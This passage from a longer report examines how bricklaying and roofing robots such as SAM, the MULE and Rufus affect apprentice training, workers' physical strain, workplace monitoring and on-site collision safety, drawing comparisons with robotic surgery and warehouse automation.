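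German apprentices now take their exam in two parts. The first, in the second year, consists of an eight-hour practical task and two hours of written questions, and counts for 40 percent of the result. The final exam counts for the other 60 percent, half of it for practical work, according to a flyer from the German builders' federation, ZDB (2026). Apprentices therefore have to show an examiner some finished work about a year before qualifying, while American apprenticeships rely more on logged hours.

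Few American roofers get training this structured. Their union runs apprenticeships, but most people join a crew as helpers and learn as they go. They typically start with tear-off, carrying and clean-up, move on to nailing full shingles on an open slope, and learn valleys and flashing once a foreman trusts them. Nobody sets the number of hours a helper should spend on each step, so the records wouldn't show if a robot eliminated one.

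### What a manual can't teach

A mason can tell from the drag on the trowel that the mortar is stiffening. An experienced one also notices when the courses are rising too high to meet the top of a window, and thins the next few joints by a millimetre each. A manual can describe both skills, but a beginner can't learn either just by reading about it.

Carl Haas, an engineer at the University of Waterloo in Canada, says skilled workers acquire "a kind of physical wisdom that they can't even articulate". According to the university's *Researchers using AI to learn from expert bricklayers*, master masons don't follow the standard lifting rules that novices learn. They swing blocks more than they lift them and bend their backs less.

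Haas's group measured some of this skill in *Improving Health and Productivity of Construction Workers* (Alwasel, Ryu and colleagues, 2017). They fitted 21 masons with 17 motion sensors each and had them lay 45 concrete blocks to complete a wall. Novices laid 0.67 blocks a minute, masons with one year's experience 0.99, those with three years 1.23 and journeymen with more than five years 1.8. All the walls were acceptable. The apprentices with three years' experience put the most load on their backs, which suggests that masons learn to work fast before they learn to limit that load.

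Journeymen were almost 50% faster than people at the end of a three-year apprenticeship, so masons seem to learn a good deal after they qualify. But each group had only about five people, and the researchers compared different people instead of following the same ones over time. Some of the gap may exist because slow or clumsy masons left the trade before reaching five years. The test also covered only a small part of the job. At 1.8 blocks a minute, a journeyman would finish a normal day's 125 to 160 blocks in less than an hour and a half.

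A later paper from the same line of research, *Crafting Safe and Efficient Masonry Practices*, compared how novices, apprentices and experts bend and twist while building a block wall. The aim was to derive target joint angles from the experts' movements that an instructor could use for coaching.

Most of what masons know about protecting their muscles still passes from one mason to another. McFarland, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes, needs, and opportunities for training on musculoskeletal disorder risk reduction*, interviewed eight instructors at a masonry training centre in Ontario. Six had learned this from other masons, and only one mentioned learning it from a course. A bricklayer had taught one instructor to spread mortar by turning the hand instead of moving the whole shoulder. Another instructor stops apprentices who flick mortar into the air to make it stick to the trowel,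 and shows them that a light tap on the board is enough.

These interviews were about injuries, so they probably understate how much of the rest of the trade apprentices learn in class. Still, to correct a flick of the wrist, an experienced person has to be close by while the apprentice spreads mortar.

### The practice that robots could take

Apprentices may learn less when a robot lays bricks. Beginners practise on long, plain walls, which robots are taking over, and the corners and openings that remain are too hard for a beginner. This is an inference, and nobody appears to have tested it by following apprentices at a firm with a bricklaying robot.

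The American model apprenticeship supports the first step, since its classes don't cover openings until the third of four stages, but it doesn't record how many of the 1,500 to 2,000 laying hours apprentices spend on plain walls. The best evidence for the second step comes from the Poff Federal Building, where SAM laid 70 percent of the bricks.

If a robot did 70 percent of the laying on every job, an apprentice would lose 1,050 to 1,400 hours of practice. Few firms could keep a robot that busy. If it worked on a third of an apprentice's jobs, the loss would be 350 to 470 hours, or about 8 percent of the site training, which is significant but probably manageable.

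Even with a robot on the job, people still lay many of the bricks. At the Poff building, they laid about 107,000, which would take one mason about 214 days at 500 a day. The minimum of 1,500 laying hours takes 188 days, so one large job with a robot could in principle provide enough bricks for an apprentice to meet it. But many of those bricks would be awkward to lay, and a foreman with a deadline would probably give them to the fastest mason.

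The last step is already partly out of date, because Monumental's robots also handle corners and window openings. Where such robots work, the problem is worse for apprentices, who have no easy or hard bricks left to practise on, only jobs such as setting lintels.

Robots also change what an apprentice is worth to an employer. The table combines the Canadian laying speeds with the pay scale in the American model.

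| Experience | Blocks a minute | Speed compared with a journeyman | Pay compared with a journeyman | Wage cost per block, journeyman = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.67 | 37% | 50% | 1.34 |
| One year | 0.99 | 55% | 50% | 0.91 |
| Three years | 1.23 | 68% | 75% | 1.10 |
| Journeyman, over five years | 1.8 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

After about a year, an apprentice on a plain wall costs roughly as much per block as a journeyman, not counting the journeyman's teaching time. This lets an employer train people without losing much money. But SAM's wage cost per brick is far lower, so having an apprentice build the same wall for practice becomes expensive.

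Small firms have less reason to adopt robots. By the earlier estimate, SAM needs about five and a half laying days per job to break even, so garden walls, house extensions and repairs will probably remain manual for some time. Apprentices at those firms would still get plenty of practice at plain brickwork. The risk of losing that practice is greater at contractors that build schools, hospitals and large housing estates.

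The roofing robot Rufus nails full shingles, a task helpers usually learn before valleys and flashing. A beginner can learn it fairly quickly, so losing this practice matters less than losing hundreds of hours of bricklaying practice. If the firm still hires a helper, one who refills the robot while a roofer flashes a chimney nearby might even see more of the difficult work than before.

### Surgeons who lost practice to a robot

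The best evidence on lost practice comes from hospitals. Matt Beane, who teaches at the University of California, Santa Barbara, spent two years studying how trainee surgeons learned to operate with robots. He watched 94 operations, lasting 478 hours in total, at five American hospitals, then interviewed surgeons and trainees at 13 more. Beane describes the work in an IEEE Spectrum article, which SurgRob reposted as *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022).

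Open surgery usually takes four hands, so the senior surgeon needs the resident, but a surgeon at a robot's console can control all the instruments alone. As a result, residents get "ten to twenty times less practice," Beane said in *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning* (UC Santa Barbara, 2020). *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (Beane, 2020) describes a resident who would be lucky to operate for 15 minutes of a four-hour procedure.

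Surgical robots record who is using the controls, so researchers can now check such estimates. Guo, Elharake and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of trainee autonomy in robotic-assisted lung resections using objective performance indicators*, analysed 59 lung operations at Ohio State University. Junior residents accounted for 2 percent of active instrument time and senior trainees for 23 percent. The senior trainees did 42 percent of the simplest step but only 14 percent of the work around the pulmonary artery, where a mistake is most dangerous.

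These figures support Beane's account, but the study had no open operations for comparison, so it can't show how much practice the robot took away. Operations in which trainees did more of the work weren't significantly longer or more expensive. Surgeons may have given those trainees easier cases, but the result casts some doubt on the idea that teaching always slows the work down. Residents' own impressions aren't fully reliable either, because trainees can do more at the console than they think, according to *Residents underestimate their robotic performance* (Yoder, Elson and colleagues, 2024).

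A minority of the residents in Beane's study became competent anyway, through what he calls "shadow learning", which bent the usual rules of medical training. Some specialised in robots from medical school onwards and neglected general surgery. Beane doubts they could cope if something went wrong and they had to remove the robot and open the patient up. Others practised on simulators and watched videos, in one case the same hour-long recording about 200 times. Published recordings tend to show operations that went well, so they teach little about recovering from mistakes. Some residents found places where they could operate with little supervision, such as hospitals whose own surgeons were new to the robot.

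*Shadow Learning* (2018), the journal article on the research, links these methods to overspecialised surgeons and a shrinking supply of experts relative to demand.

Much of this could happen in bricklaying. A robot lets a contractor manage without the extra worker, a job that used to go to a learner. Crews also still need hand skills, because someone has to finish the wall when SAM stops halfway up. Early specialisation in this trade would produce an operator who can run the machine but can't build a corner.

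Some differences favour masons. Unlike a surgeon operating on a patient, an apprentice can take down a bad practice wall and start again. Training centres often use a weak lime mortar so that they can clean the bricks and reuse them. A young bricklayer can also struggle alone on a garden wall without doing much harm. An apprentice who works behind SAM gets a lot of real practice at tooling joints.

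Other differences make bricklaying skills more vulnerable than surgical skills. A surgeon controls the surgical robot throughout, so at least the expert keeps practising. SAM lays bricks by itself, so the journeyman loses practice as well as the apprentice. Teaching hospitals also exist partly to train surgeons, but a masonry firm can stop taking apprentices.

Beane recommends giving trainees real work near the limit of their ability. On a building site, an apprentice could build a corner or the side of a window with a journeyman beside them while the robot lays the wall in between. The journeyman's day would cost about $304, a fifth of the $1,500 in wages that SAM saves on a good day before the cost of renting it. The savings from a busy robot could therefore pay for the teaching, but contractors don't have to spend the money that way.

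### Braverman's argument and the reply

Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith, argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that employers have strong reasons to take skill out of work. Managers study how craft workers do a job, plan it themselves and divide it into simple tasks. They can then pay craft wages only for the parts that need craft skill and hire lower-paid workers for the rest. Workers lose bargaining power because they no longer understand the whole job and are easier to replace.

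Bricklaying was an early subject of this kind of study. In the early twentieth century Frank Gilbreth, an American contractor who had started as a bricklayer, analysed the movements needed to lay a brick and cut them from 18 to about five. Frederick Taylor, the engineer whose system of management Braverman criticised, presented Gilbreth's work as a model.

SAM fits Braverman's description quite well, since the planning goes into the digital map and the crew is left with loading bricks and cleaning up joints. But paying the operator a tender's wage instead of a mason's would save about $66 a day, a small fraction of what the robot saves by laying faster. A skilled mason who kept the robot running even slightly better would be worth the higher wage.

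Supporters of construction robots reply that the skilled work shifts to setting up, inspecting and repairing. In Michigan Engineering's *Remodeling the construction industry*, Carol Menassa, an engineer at the University of Michigan, said she wants people on building sites to be "planners, facilitators and problem-solvers". The economist Betsey Stevenson argued in the same article that low productivity growth limits wages, so more output per worker would leave employers room to pay more.

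Overseeing a bricklaying robot takes skill, since someone has to notice that the first course is out of level or the mortar is too wet. But there is less of this work than there was bricklaying, so some people will move up while others leave or load bricks. Average skill could stay the same even as the mid-level jobs disappear, which would be bad for apprentices because they become experts by doing those jobs.

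It's also unclear how people will learn to inspect brickwork if they have laid very little. Surgical training again gives reason for concern. *Impact of robotic total hip and knee arthroplasty*, a review of robotic joint replacement, describes trainees' work shifting towards planning cases and running software. In one survey it cites, only 44.4 percent of trainees with robotic training had been given increasing independence in robotic cases, and most were uncomfortable using the system alone. Even where higher-skilled work exists, beginners may not get much chance to do it.

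### What construction workers hope and fear

Construction workers have mixed expectations about robots. In *Rethinking Work in the Age of Robots*, Obi-Rapu and Simmons interviewed 12 people from the American Midwest before and after each session of a two-day workshop. Seven were managers or foremen and five were in the trades, including a carpenter and a drywall finisher. They watched a video, worked with a virtual robot that installed drywall and then handled tools with a physical robot.

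Many workers hoped that robots would spare their bodies and lengthen their careers. Several wanted to learn to program and repair the machines so they could fix problems on site without outside help. One general foreman asked, if the technology kept advancing, "shouldn't I also advance with it?" Managers thought more about profit and control, and one said a trusted robot would let him "weed out" troublesome employees.

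The participants also worried about losing their jobs and falling behind in training. Many feared isolation. A superintendent said it would be boring to spend all day on site with only a robot, and another participant wondered whether workers would have to replace their slang with standard terms so a robot could understand them.

Working alone beside a machine could hurt an apprentice's learning as well as morale. The Ontario instructors learned much of what they know from other masons, often through a casual correction or a story, and an apprentice without coworkers nearby would miss many of these exchanges.

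The sample was small and consisted entirely of white men. They had volunteered for a robot workshop, so they were probably more enthusiastic about robots than most workers. None was listed as a bricklayer or roofer. They were predicting how robots would affect their work, so interviews with crews that have used SAM or Monumental's machines for a year would be more informative.

### What training bodies are doing

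Alsever reported that the bricklayers' union was training members on SAM and MULE in 2019. By then, Construction Robotics had used its machines on 165 sites over three years, according to the same report, so relatively few members would have needed the training.

Training on SAM takes three to five days, though Todd Berich's crew in Colorado spent several weeks on it. Five full days is less than 1 percent of the shortest American apprenticeship. That much training may be enough for a journeyman who already understands brickwork, but it wouldn't teach a newcomer why a wall is going wrong.

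Other trades have similarly added machines to their courses. A training centre run by the operating engineers' union in Minnesota teaches apprentices and experienced members to use drones and GPS-guided equipment, according to ENR.

Germany has gone further by rewriting its national rules. In *Neuordnung Bauberufe*, a presentation published by the Nuremberg chamber of commerce, Frauenknecht (2025) summarises one reason for the change as "mehr Hightech, weniger Handwerk" (more high tech, less handcraft). The presentation mentions digital plans, digital tools, machine controls and prefabricated parts. Knowing how to use these helps an apprentice work with a robot, but it doesn't replace practice at laying bricks.

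Germany's previous apprenticeship rules dated from 1999. If the new ones last as long, they will still apply in 2053, and bricklaying robots will probably have changed many times by then. It therefore makes sense to teach apprentices how to read a digital plan and check a machine's work, rather than how to operate one particular model.

Training centres could also replace some of the lost practice. Germany's shared centres already let apprentices practise on walls without the pressure of a paying job, and the Bildungsakademie der Bauwirtschaft Baden-Württemberg, which runs several of them, expects their role to grow under the new rules. In the American model, making up 350 lost laying hours in class would increase the 432 class hours by about 80 percent. Employers or unions would have to pay for instructors, space and materials, with no revenue from the practice walls.

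*Human-centered assessment of robotics and exoskeletons in construction industry* describes another option, an experimental robot that picks bricks off a pile and hands them to the bricklayer at a comfortable height. An apprentice working with it would still spread the mortar and set every brick. The robot would save much less labour than SAM, so contractors would have less reason to buy it.

### Robots that learn from workers

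Researchers at the University of Michigan want robots to learn as apprentices do, by watching and listening to experienced workers. The US National Science Foundation gave the team $2 million for a three-year project with the University of Florida and Washington State University, according to Michigan Engineering's *“Robot assistants” project aims to reinvent construction industry*. Denise Simmons, who co-wrote the interview study, was one of the researchers.

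In the team's early system, a worker in a virtual-reality headset points to a sheet of drywall and shows where it should go. The robot plans its movements and displays them on a virtual copy of the site. The worker can approve the plan, change it or ask for another. The researchers planned to add software that would save the corrections so that the next sheet would go up faster. They also promised free teaching materials and were developing courses with unions and community colleges that would combine classroom, site and virtual-reality training.

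The robot was slow in the laboratory, and the team mainly wanted to work out how people and machines should cooperate. Drywall is also easier than brick in one important way, because it needs no wet mortar. A headset can record where a worker wants a sheet to go, but it can't record how a trowel feels in stiffening mortar.

Comparing the robot to an apprentice overlooks that human apprentices eventually become the experts who train others. If contractors take on robots in place of apprentices, fewer people will learn the trade, but the robots will still need corrections from people who know it. Michigan's training courses could help, but only if they include enough hands-on work for trainees to recognise a bad plan.

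Capturing workers' skill also raises the question of who owns it. The Michigan articles don't discuss this, and the issue isn't limited to robots. In a South Korean study, *Productivity Measurement through IMU-Based Detailed Activity Recognition Using Machine Learning*, 30 masons, each with more than ten years' experience, wore motion sensors on an apartment site so that their productivity could be measured. The Waterloo researchers collected similar data to help apprentices move better. In principle, either set of recordings could also help train a robot.

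Masons have little legal claim to their techniques because American copyright law doesn't protect methods of working, such as a way of spreading mortar. Recordings of masons' work and the software trained on them generally belong to whoever made them, unless a contract says otherwise. Masons can still take their skill to another employer, but a firm that owns the software can install it on all its machines, including those that compete with the same masons for work.

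A worker's correction to a robot can be worth far more than the hour's pay the worker received for it, because it can spread to a whole fleet overnight. There is a reasonable argument that wages already cover this, since employers pay workers to teach apprentices, and masons learned most of their skills from other masons without paying a royalty. But teaching an apprentice adds only one bricklayer, who takes years to become fast.

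Paying masons for each correction would be difficult, because the software would combine thousands of small contributions. A collective agreement would be simpler. American actors won rules on consent and payment for digital copies of themselves in their 2023 contract, and a bricklayers' union could seek something similar for recorded movements and corrections. No masonry agreement of this kind seems to exist yet. The American bricklayers' union and its employers already have a joint training institute, described in US Department of Labor guidelines (2013). Robot owners could pay into its apprenticeship programmes to help fund the practice that apprentices lose when a robot lays the easy bricks.

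## Whether robots make the work lighter, faster or more closely watched

Lifting and bending wear masons out, and falls kill roofers, so a robot would have to help the two trades in different ways. In both trades, a robot can make each brick or shingle easier to handle but still leave workers more tired at the end of the day, because they have to handle many more.

Researchers and official agencies have measured strain and falls among workers on active building sites, but almost nobody has measured how robots affect either. The evidence on robots' effects comes from contractors' own output counts, laboratory tests, calculations and other industries.

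### Falls from roofs

In 2024, 104 American roofers died from injuries at work, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Rate and number of fatal work injuries in selected occupations*. That is 48.7 deaths per 100,000 full-time workers, compared with 3.3 for all workers. Among the occupations listed, only logging and fishing had higher rates. At the 2024 rate, someone who roofed full time for 30 years would have about a one in 70 chance of dying on the job. Falls, slips and trips caused most of the roofing industry's deaths in 2023, according to Roofing Contractor's *Roofing remains a top 3 deadliest occupation in the US*.

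Many more roofers survive a fall than die from one. In 2016, about 87 in every 10,000 full-time roofers missed work after falling to a lower level, 17 times the rate for all workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Roofers and painters had highest rates of nonfatal falls* (2018).

Rufus could reduce the time people spend on each roof. By the earlier estimate, it makes a crew 1.2 times as productive on a house where shingling takes half the labour, so the crew spends 17 percent fewer hours there. If falls were spread evenly over those hours, falls per roof would also drop by about 17 percent. But if the firm used the spare time to take on more roofs, each roofer would spend as long at height as before.

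Falls probably aren't spread evenly across the roof, either. The robot takes over the open middle of the slope and leaves the work near the edges to people. Renovate Robotics doesn't appear to have published any fall records for Rufus, which has done too few roofs for them to show much.

About 70 percent of fatal falls in construction happen in firms with ten or fewer employees, according to the CDC, the US public health agency. Those firms are the least likely to lease a robot. Harnesses and guardrails would protect their workers on every roof, including those too complicated for a robot.

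### What a mason lifts in a day

*The Mule* (Porter, 2020) estimates that a mason lifts 6,000 to 7,000 pounds of concrete block on a typical day. Porter works for the Masonry Advisory Council, which promotes masonry, but safety researchers give similar figures. CPWR's *Back Injuries* (2019), a warning leaflet from the American building unions' research centre, assumes 200 blocks of 38 pounds, or 7,600 pounds a day. All of these figures are a block's weight multiplied by a day's count. At the handbook average of 125 heavyweight blocks, a mason would lift about 4,500 pounds, so 6,000 to 7,000 pounds describes a fast day.

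Hess, Kincl and colleagues (2010), in *Ergonomic evaluation of masons laying concrete masonry units and autoclaved aerated concrete*, observed 41 masons on construction sites. Those laying ordinary concrete blocks held each one for an average of 6.7 seconds. At 200 blocks a day, a mason lifts more than three tonnes and spends about 22 minutes holding blocks.

The researchers also estimated the force that squeezes a mason's lower back when he or she picks a block up from the ground. For ordinary blocks it was 4.3 kilonewtons, above the 3.4 kilonewton maximum that the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US agency that researches workplace injuries, recommends. The estimate adds the pull of the mason's bent body, the block's weight multiplied by its distance from the spine, and the weight pressing straight down.

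That formula gives a rough idea of how much a lifting machine could reduce the force. Masons in the ordinary-block group weighed 89 kg on average. When a mason of that weight bends forward 60 degrees, about 60 percent of the force comes from the mason's own body and 40 percent from the block. A machine that carried the whole block would cut the force to about 2.6 kilonewtons, below the limit, even if the mason still had to bend.

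Lighter materials don't always reduce the force on a mason's back. The other masons in the study laid aerated concrete, which weighs a third less for the same volume, but their blocks were much longer and sometimes thicker. The estimated force on their backs was higher, at 4.9 kilonewtons. They reported less back pain than the first group, though the two groups worked on different sites and the researchers didn't assign the materials at random.

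Masonry had the highest rate of back injuries of any American construction trade in 2005, about 75 per 10,000 full-time workers. Across construction, the rate of strain injuries that led to days off work fell from 33.9 per 10,000 in 2011–12 to 16.5 in 2023–24, according to Risk & Insurance's *Older Construction Workers Show Mixed Chronic Disease Picture*. Robots were too scarce to have caused that fall. A contractor who bought a lifting machine during those years might well have seen fewer injuries even if the machine made no difference.

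### The MULE

The best-known lifting machine for masons is the MULE (Material Unit Lift Enhancer), from the makers of SAM. It stands on the scaffold or on a base on the ground, and its air-powered gripper holds the block while an arm carries the weight. The mason steers the block into place by hand, and still spreads the mortar, levels the block and taps it down. In 2020 the MULE could lift 135 pounds and cost $70,000 to buy or about $6,000 a month to rent.

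Nobody appears to have published an independent measurement of the MULE's effect on masons' backs, muscles or injury records. The claim that it reduces fatigue rests on testimony. Tim Johnson, who runs the contractor Skanska's building business in Oregon, told Salvia in *Robotic Assisted Lifting* that masons liked being less tired after shifts of up to ten hours. This is believable because the machine holds the weight, but Johnson is an executive describing how other people felt.

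Preventing injuries would not save enough to pay for a MULE, though Porter argues that it could because one bad back can cost more than $100,000. At the 2005 injury rate, a mason would have one recorded back injury in about 130 years of work. Preventing every such injury, at $100,000 each, would save about $750 a year for each mason who used the machine. Even allowing for many unreported injuries, a firm paying $6,000 a month for a MULE needs it to raise output.

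Masonry firms usually ranked safety third among their reasons for adopting aids of this kind, behind saving time and raising productivity, according to a telephone survey of 183 firms reported in Safety+Health's *Bricklayers at risk for back injury*.

The reported gains in output are large. A block manufacturer's product manager told Salvia that one contractor thought its production had risen by about 60 percent, and Porter writes that the area laid per day almost doubles in most cases. By the earlier calculation, removing the lifting could raise output by 14 percent at most, so most of the remaining gain must come from larger blocks. With a MULE, one mason can place blocks 32 inches long, twice the usual length, which would otherwise take two people to lift.

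At an arts centre in Beaverton, Oregon, Skanska counted 75 heavy 12-inch blocks a day from a two-man team before it used the MULE, or 37.5 per person. With the MULE, each mason placed 89, about 2.4 times as many. The machine takes the weight off the mason's back, but each mason now spreads mortar for, levels and taps more than twice as many blocks. The effect on hands, wrists and shoulders has not been measured.

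The MULE also has to stay in one place for a while to be worth using. Salvia's sources say that corners, tight spaces and frequent moves use up the time it saves, so masons on small jobs with many corners will still do the heavy lifting themselves.

### A trial with lighter blocks

Researchers can test whether a change like this helps. In *Effect of concrete block weight and wall height on electromyographic activity*, Anton, Rosecrance and colleagues (2005) asked 21 experienced masons to each build two seven-course walls in a laboratory, one with standard 16.3 kg blocks and one with 11.8 kg blocks of the same size. They varied the order of the two walls so that tiredness would not favour one kind of block.

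Electrodes on the skin recorded electrical activity in the muscles of the forearms, shoulders and lower back. This activity rises as a muscle works harder. Every mason built both walls, so the researchers could compare each person with himself.

| Measure | Light blocks compared with standard blocks |
|---|---|
| Time to build the wall | 15.8 minutes against 16.4, no reliable difference |
| Average heart rate | 103 beats a minute against 105, too small to matter |
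| Muscles on the back of the forearm | 13 to 16% less activity |
| Lower back, top course | 17 to 22% less activity |
| Upper back and shoulders | no reliable difference |

The blocks were 28 percent lighter, but this eased the strain only modestly, and not at all in some muscles. Wall height mattered much more. On the seventh course, about 1.4 metres up, the shoulder muscle on the mason's weaker side worked roughly ten times as hard as on the third. An adjustable scaffold that keeps the work below shoulder height might spare the shoulders more than a lighter block does, and it is much simpler than a robot.

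A MULE removes all of the weight instead of a quarter, so its effects should be larger. The same study design could test it but would leave out a lot. Anton and colleagues measured a short stretch of work without mortar on the ends of the blocks, and they recorded muscle activity, which is only an indirect sign of who will have a bad back in ten years.

The paper also reports that one large American contractor expected each mason to lay 165 standard blocks a day, or 185 light ones. Laying 165 light blocks would have cut a mason's daily load by about 740 kg. Laying 185 cut it by about 510 kg, so the extra output removed roughly a third of the saving. Each mason also had to spread mortar for 12 percent more blocks.

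### Gilbreth's faster bricklayers

Long before robots, employers were raising bricklayers' output by making the work easier. Before Frank Gilbreth's motion study, masons commonly bent to the scaffold floor for each brick, turned it to find its best face and tapped it into place with the trowel. Gilbreth built an adjustable scaffold with a shelf that kept bricks and mortar near waist height. Lower-paid labourers set the bricks out with the best face showing, and softer mortar let the mason press each one down by hand.

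Frederick Taylor reported that cutting the motions needed to lay a brick from 18 to five raised output on a thick wall from 120 bricks an hour to 350. Taylor was promoting Gilbreth's approach, so the figures may overstate its benefits. If they are right, a mason's motions fell from 2,160 an hour to 1,750, but the weight of bricks lifted almost tripled, from about 240 kg an hour to 700 kg, assuming 2 kg a brick.

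Both sides of the argument could cite those numbers. Gilbreth had removed much of the stooping, which is hard on the back, but the mason was also handling far more bricks with fewer small pauses. Union bricklayers worried about jobs, pay and pace, and in 1911 they struck against Gilbreth's system at Glens Falls, New York.

Gilbreth's masons worked faster but still spread the mortar and placed each brick, so their work stayed fairly varied. When a robot lays the bricks, people are left with a narrower set of tasks.

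### Tooling behind a machine

A mason working by hand lays about 450 bricks a day and tools the joints around them. Each American modular brick adds about 27 cm of joint, so the mason runs an iron along roughly 120 metres of mortar. If SAM lays 3,000 bricks and one mason finishes all of them, the distance grows to about 810 metres. At the same speed, tooling would take five hours instead of 45 minutes.

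The mason holds much the same posture throughout, reaching up for the high joints and crouching for the low ones. The robot and the mortar set the pace, because the arm adds a brick about every ten seconds and the mason has to reach each joint before the mortar gets too hard. But the mason no longer lifts 450 bricks or scoops mortar for them.

*Coming Soon to a Construction Jobsite Near You*, by the insurer Amerisure, lists loading materials among the jobs that stay with the crew, and loading may be the heavier part of the work. The table compares SAM's crew with two masons and a tender working by hand, assuming 2 kg bricks.

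| Work in a day | By hand, 900 bricks | With SAM, 3,000 bricks |
|---|---|---|
| Bricks the tender handles | 1.8 tonnes | 6 tonnes |
| Bricks each mason lifts | 0.9 tonnes | very few |
| Joints each mason tools, one mason | not applicable | 810 metres |
| Joints each mason tools, two masons | 120 metres | 405 metres |

Six tonnes is almost twice what a mason lifts when laying 200 concrete blocks. Tenders already have the highest rate of overexertion injuries in construction, according to Safety+Health. SAM may therefore shift the strain from masons to tenders, the lowest-paid workers on the crew. Monumental's robots bring the bricks and mortar themselves, so tenders who work with them should avoid most of this strain.

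These figures are calculations, and nobody seems to have put sensors on a crew working with SAM. A foreman could spread the strain by rotating people between loading, tooling and the control panel, but the second tooling mason would add about $300 a day to the cost.

Crews may also work longer days. According to Hudson's *Could a brick-laying robot disrupt the construction industry?*, SAM's crew worked 10 to 12 hours a day to lay 121,000 bricks on a job in Virginia. This was probably the Poff Federal Building. If SAM's 3,000 bricks a day there took that long, it laid 250 to 300 an hour, and part of its lead over a mason on an eight-hour day came from the extra hours.

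### Evidence from wood assembly and warehouses

Controlled tests suggest that working with a robot can make a job lighter. In a laboratory experiment on assembling wood, people paired with a robot worked up to 29.3 percent more efficiently than people paired with another person. They were also up to 88.6 percent more accurate, and their workload was up to 20.3 percent lower.

The "up to" figures are the best results, so typical gains were smaller. Wood assembly involves no wet mortar, wind or scaffold. The experiment was also short, with no employer to raise the daily target once everyone was used to the robot. Anton's contractor raised the target after the crew got lighter blocks, which cancelled a third of the relief.

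Warehouses provide evidence from real workplaces over a longer period. In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiran Ravindran found that robots at Amazon's American warehouses were associated with about 40 percent fewer severe injuries but 77 percent more of the less severe ones. The robots bring shelves to workers who pick out the items. These workers walk and haul less, but they make similar reaches all day at a faster pace.

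Tooling behind SAM is similar to that picker's job, because the machine takes over the heavy work and the worker spends more time on the tasks that remain. The size of the effect would probably differ, since a warehouse picker stands at one station under a quota that software tracks, whereas masons move along a wall, stop for weather and often work in crews of three or four. The study shows that a fall in serious injuries can hide a rise in minor ones, so anyone who tests a masonry robot should count both.

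### A record of every brick

SAM logs its own work. In Hudson's article, Podkaminer says, "I know what time each brick was laid," and that he also knows the weather, temperature and humidity. Hudson identifies him as Nate Podkaminer, an architect using SAM on a site, but he is probably Zak Podkaminer of Construction Robotics, SAM's maker. Both the maker and the contractor could therefore apparently see this data.

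The robot's log can also be used to track the crew, because the arm has to stop when the conveyor is empty or the mortar runs out. Someone could compare the log with the crew's schedule to work out when the tender fell behind and by how many minutes. Gilbreth had to film workers beside a fast clock to get records that detailed, but a robot produces them as it works.

Contractors have long known roughly how much a gang builds, since they often pay by the square metre. A daily total leaves the gang free to decide when to speed up or rest, but a minute-by-minute record would let a manager question each pause. Sensors worn by masons, like those in the South Korean study of 30 masons, would allow even closer monitoring, because they track the person even when no robot is running.

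The same records could help workers. If work on a wall stopped because the scaffold came late, the log would show that the crew wasn't to blame, and a gang on a day rate could use it in an argument over pay. Records of temperature and humidity could help explain why mortar failed. These benefits depend largely on whether the crew can see the data, which an employer can keep private unless a law or contract requires sharing it.

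Masonry and roofing firms could use a robot's log to set targets, dock pay or discipline workers, but none seems to have reported doing so yet.

### Robots that hit people

A robot also brings hazards that a hand crew doesn't have. Factories manage these hazards with established safety standards, from which Breloff, Earnest and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming Construction*, list four methods: stopping when a person comes near, limiting the robot's force, slowing down as people approach, and having a person guide the robot by hand. The MULE uses hand guiding. A robot that places blocks on its own must rely on the other three, and two of them require it to detect people reliably among dust, noise and stacks of material that block its view.

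Cheng, Liang and Dominguez (2024), in *Safe Operations of Construction Robots on Human-Robot Collaborative Construction Sites*, therefore asked how fast a robot could safely move if it sometimes failed to notice someone. They simulated a block hitting a male worker in two ways. In one, the block pushes the worker out of position. In the other, it strikes his back and bends his upper body forward while his legs stay still. The block has to move more slowly in the second case to keep the contact force from becoming too high.

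The resulting limits were 700 mm a second with a 17 kg block and 570 mm a second with a 25 kg block, according to Construction Briefing's *How hard should construction robots be allowed to hit human workers?*. At either limit, the moving block has a kinetic energy of about 4 joules (half its mass times its speed squared). A robot carrying one of WLTR's 52 kg blocks could move at about 400 mm a second with the same energy.

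At that speed the block would travel three metres in seven or eight seconds. WLTR takes 30 to 60 seconds to place a block, so a limit like this would not slow it much. The speed is a rough estimate because it ignores the weight of the arm, which would also hit the worker in a collision.

The simulated worker stood on dry ground with room to move. A push that would only make someone stumble on the ground could send them over the edge of a scaffold. A robot could also trap a person against a wall. Breloff and colleagues describe two workers who were seriously injured when a demolition robot pinned them against a solid structure. A speed limit that protects against a passing knock may not help then, because the machine keeps pressing.

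Construction Briefing reported in 2024 that construction has no safety standard of its own for robots working beside people. Until one exists, each contractor has to decide how close people may stand. Keeping everyone several metres away is the simplest rule for Hadrian, whose boom works from the roadside, but it would be impractical for SAM, because the mason has to tool the joints a few steps behind the arm.

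Rufus poses different risks. Its cables cross the slope where roofers walk and could trip them, and if an anchor failed, the 300-pound machine could slide towards people below. Both hazards follow from the design, though no accident with Rufus seems to have been reported. Crews can reduce the danger from a slide by keeping the ground under the slope clear while the robot runs, as they already should during tear-off.
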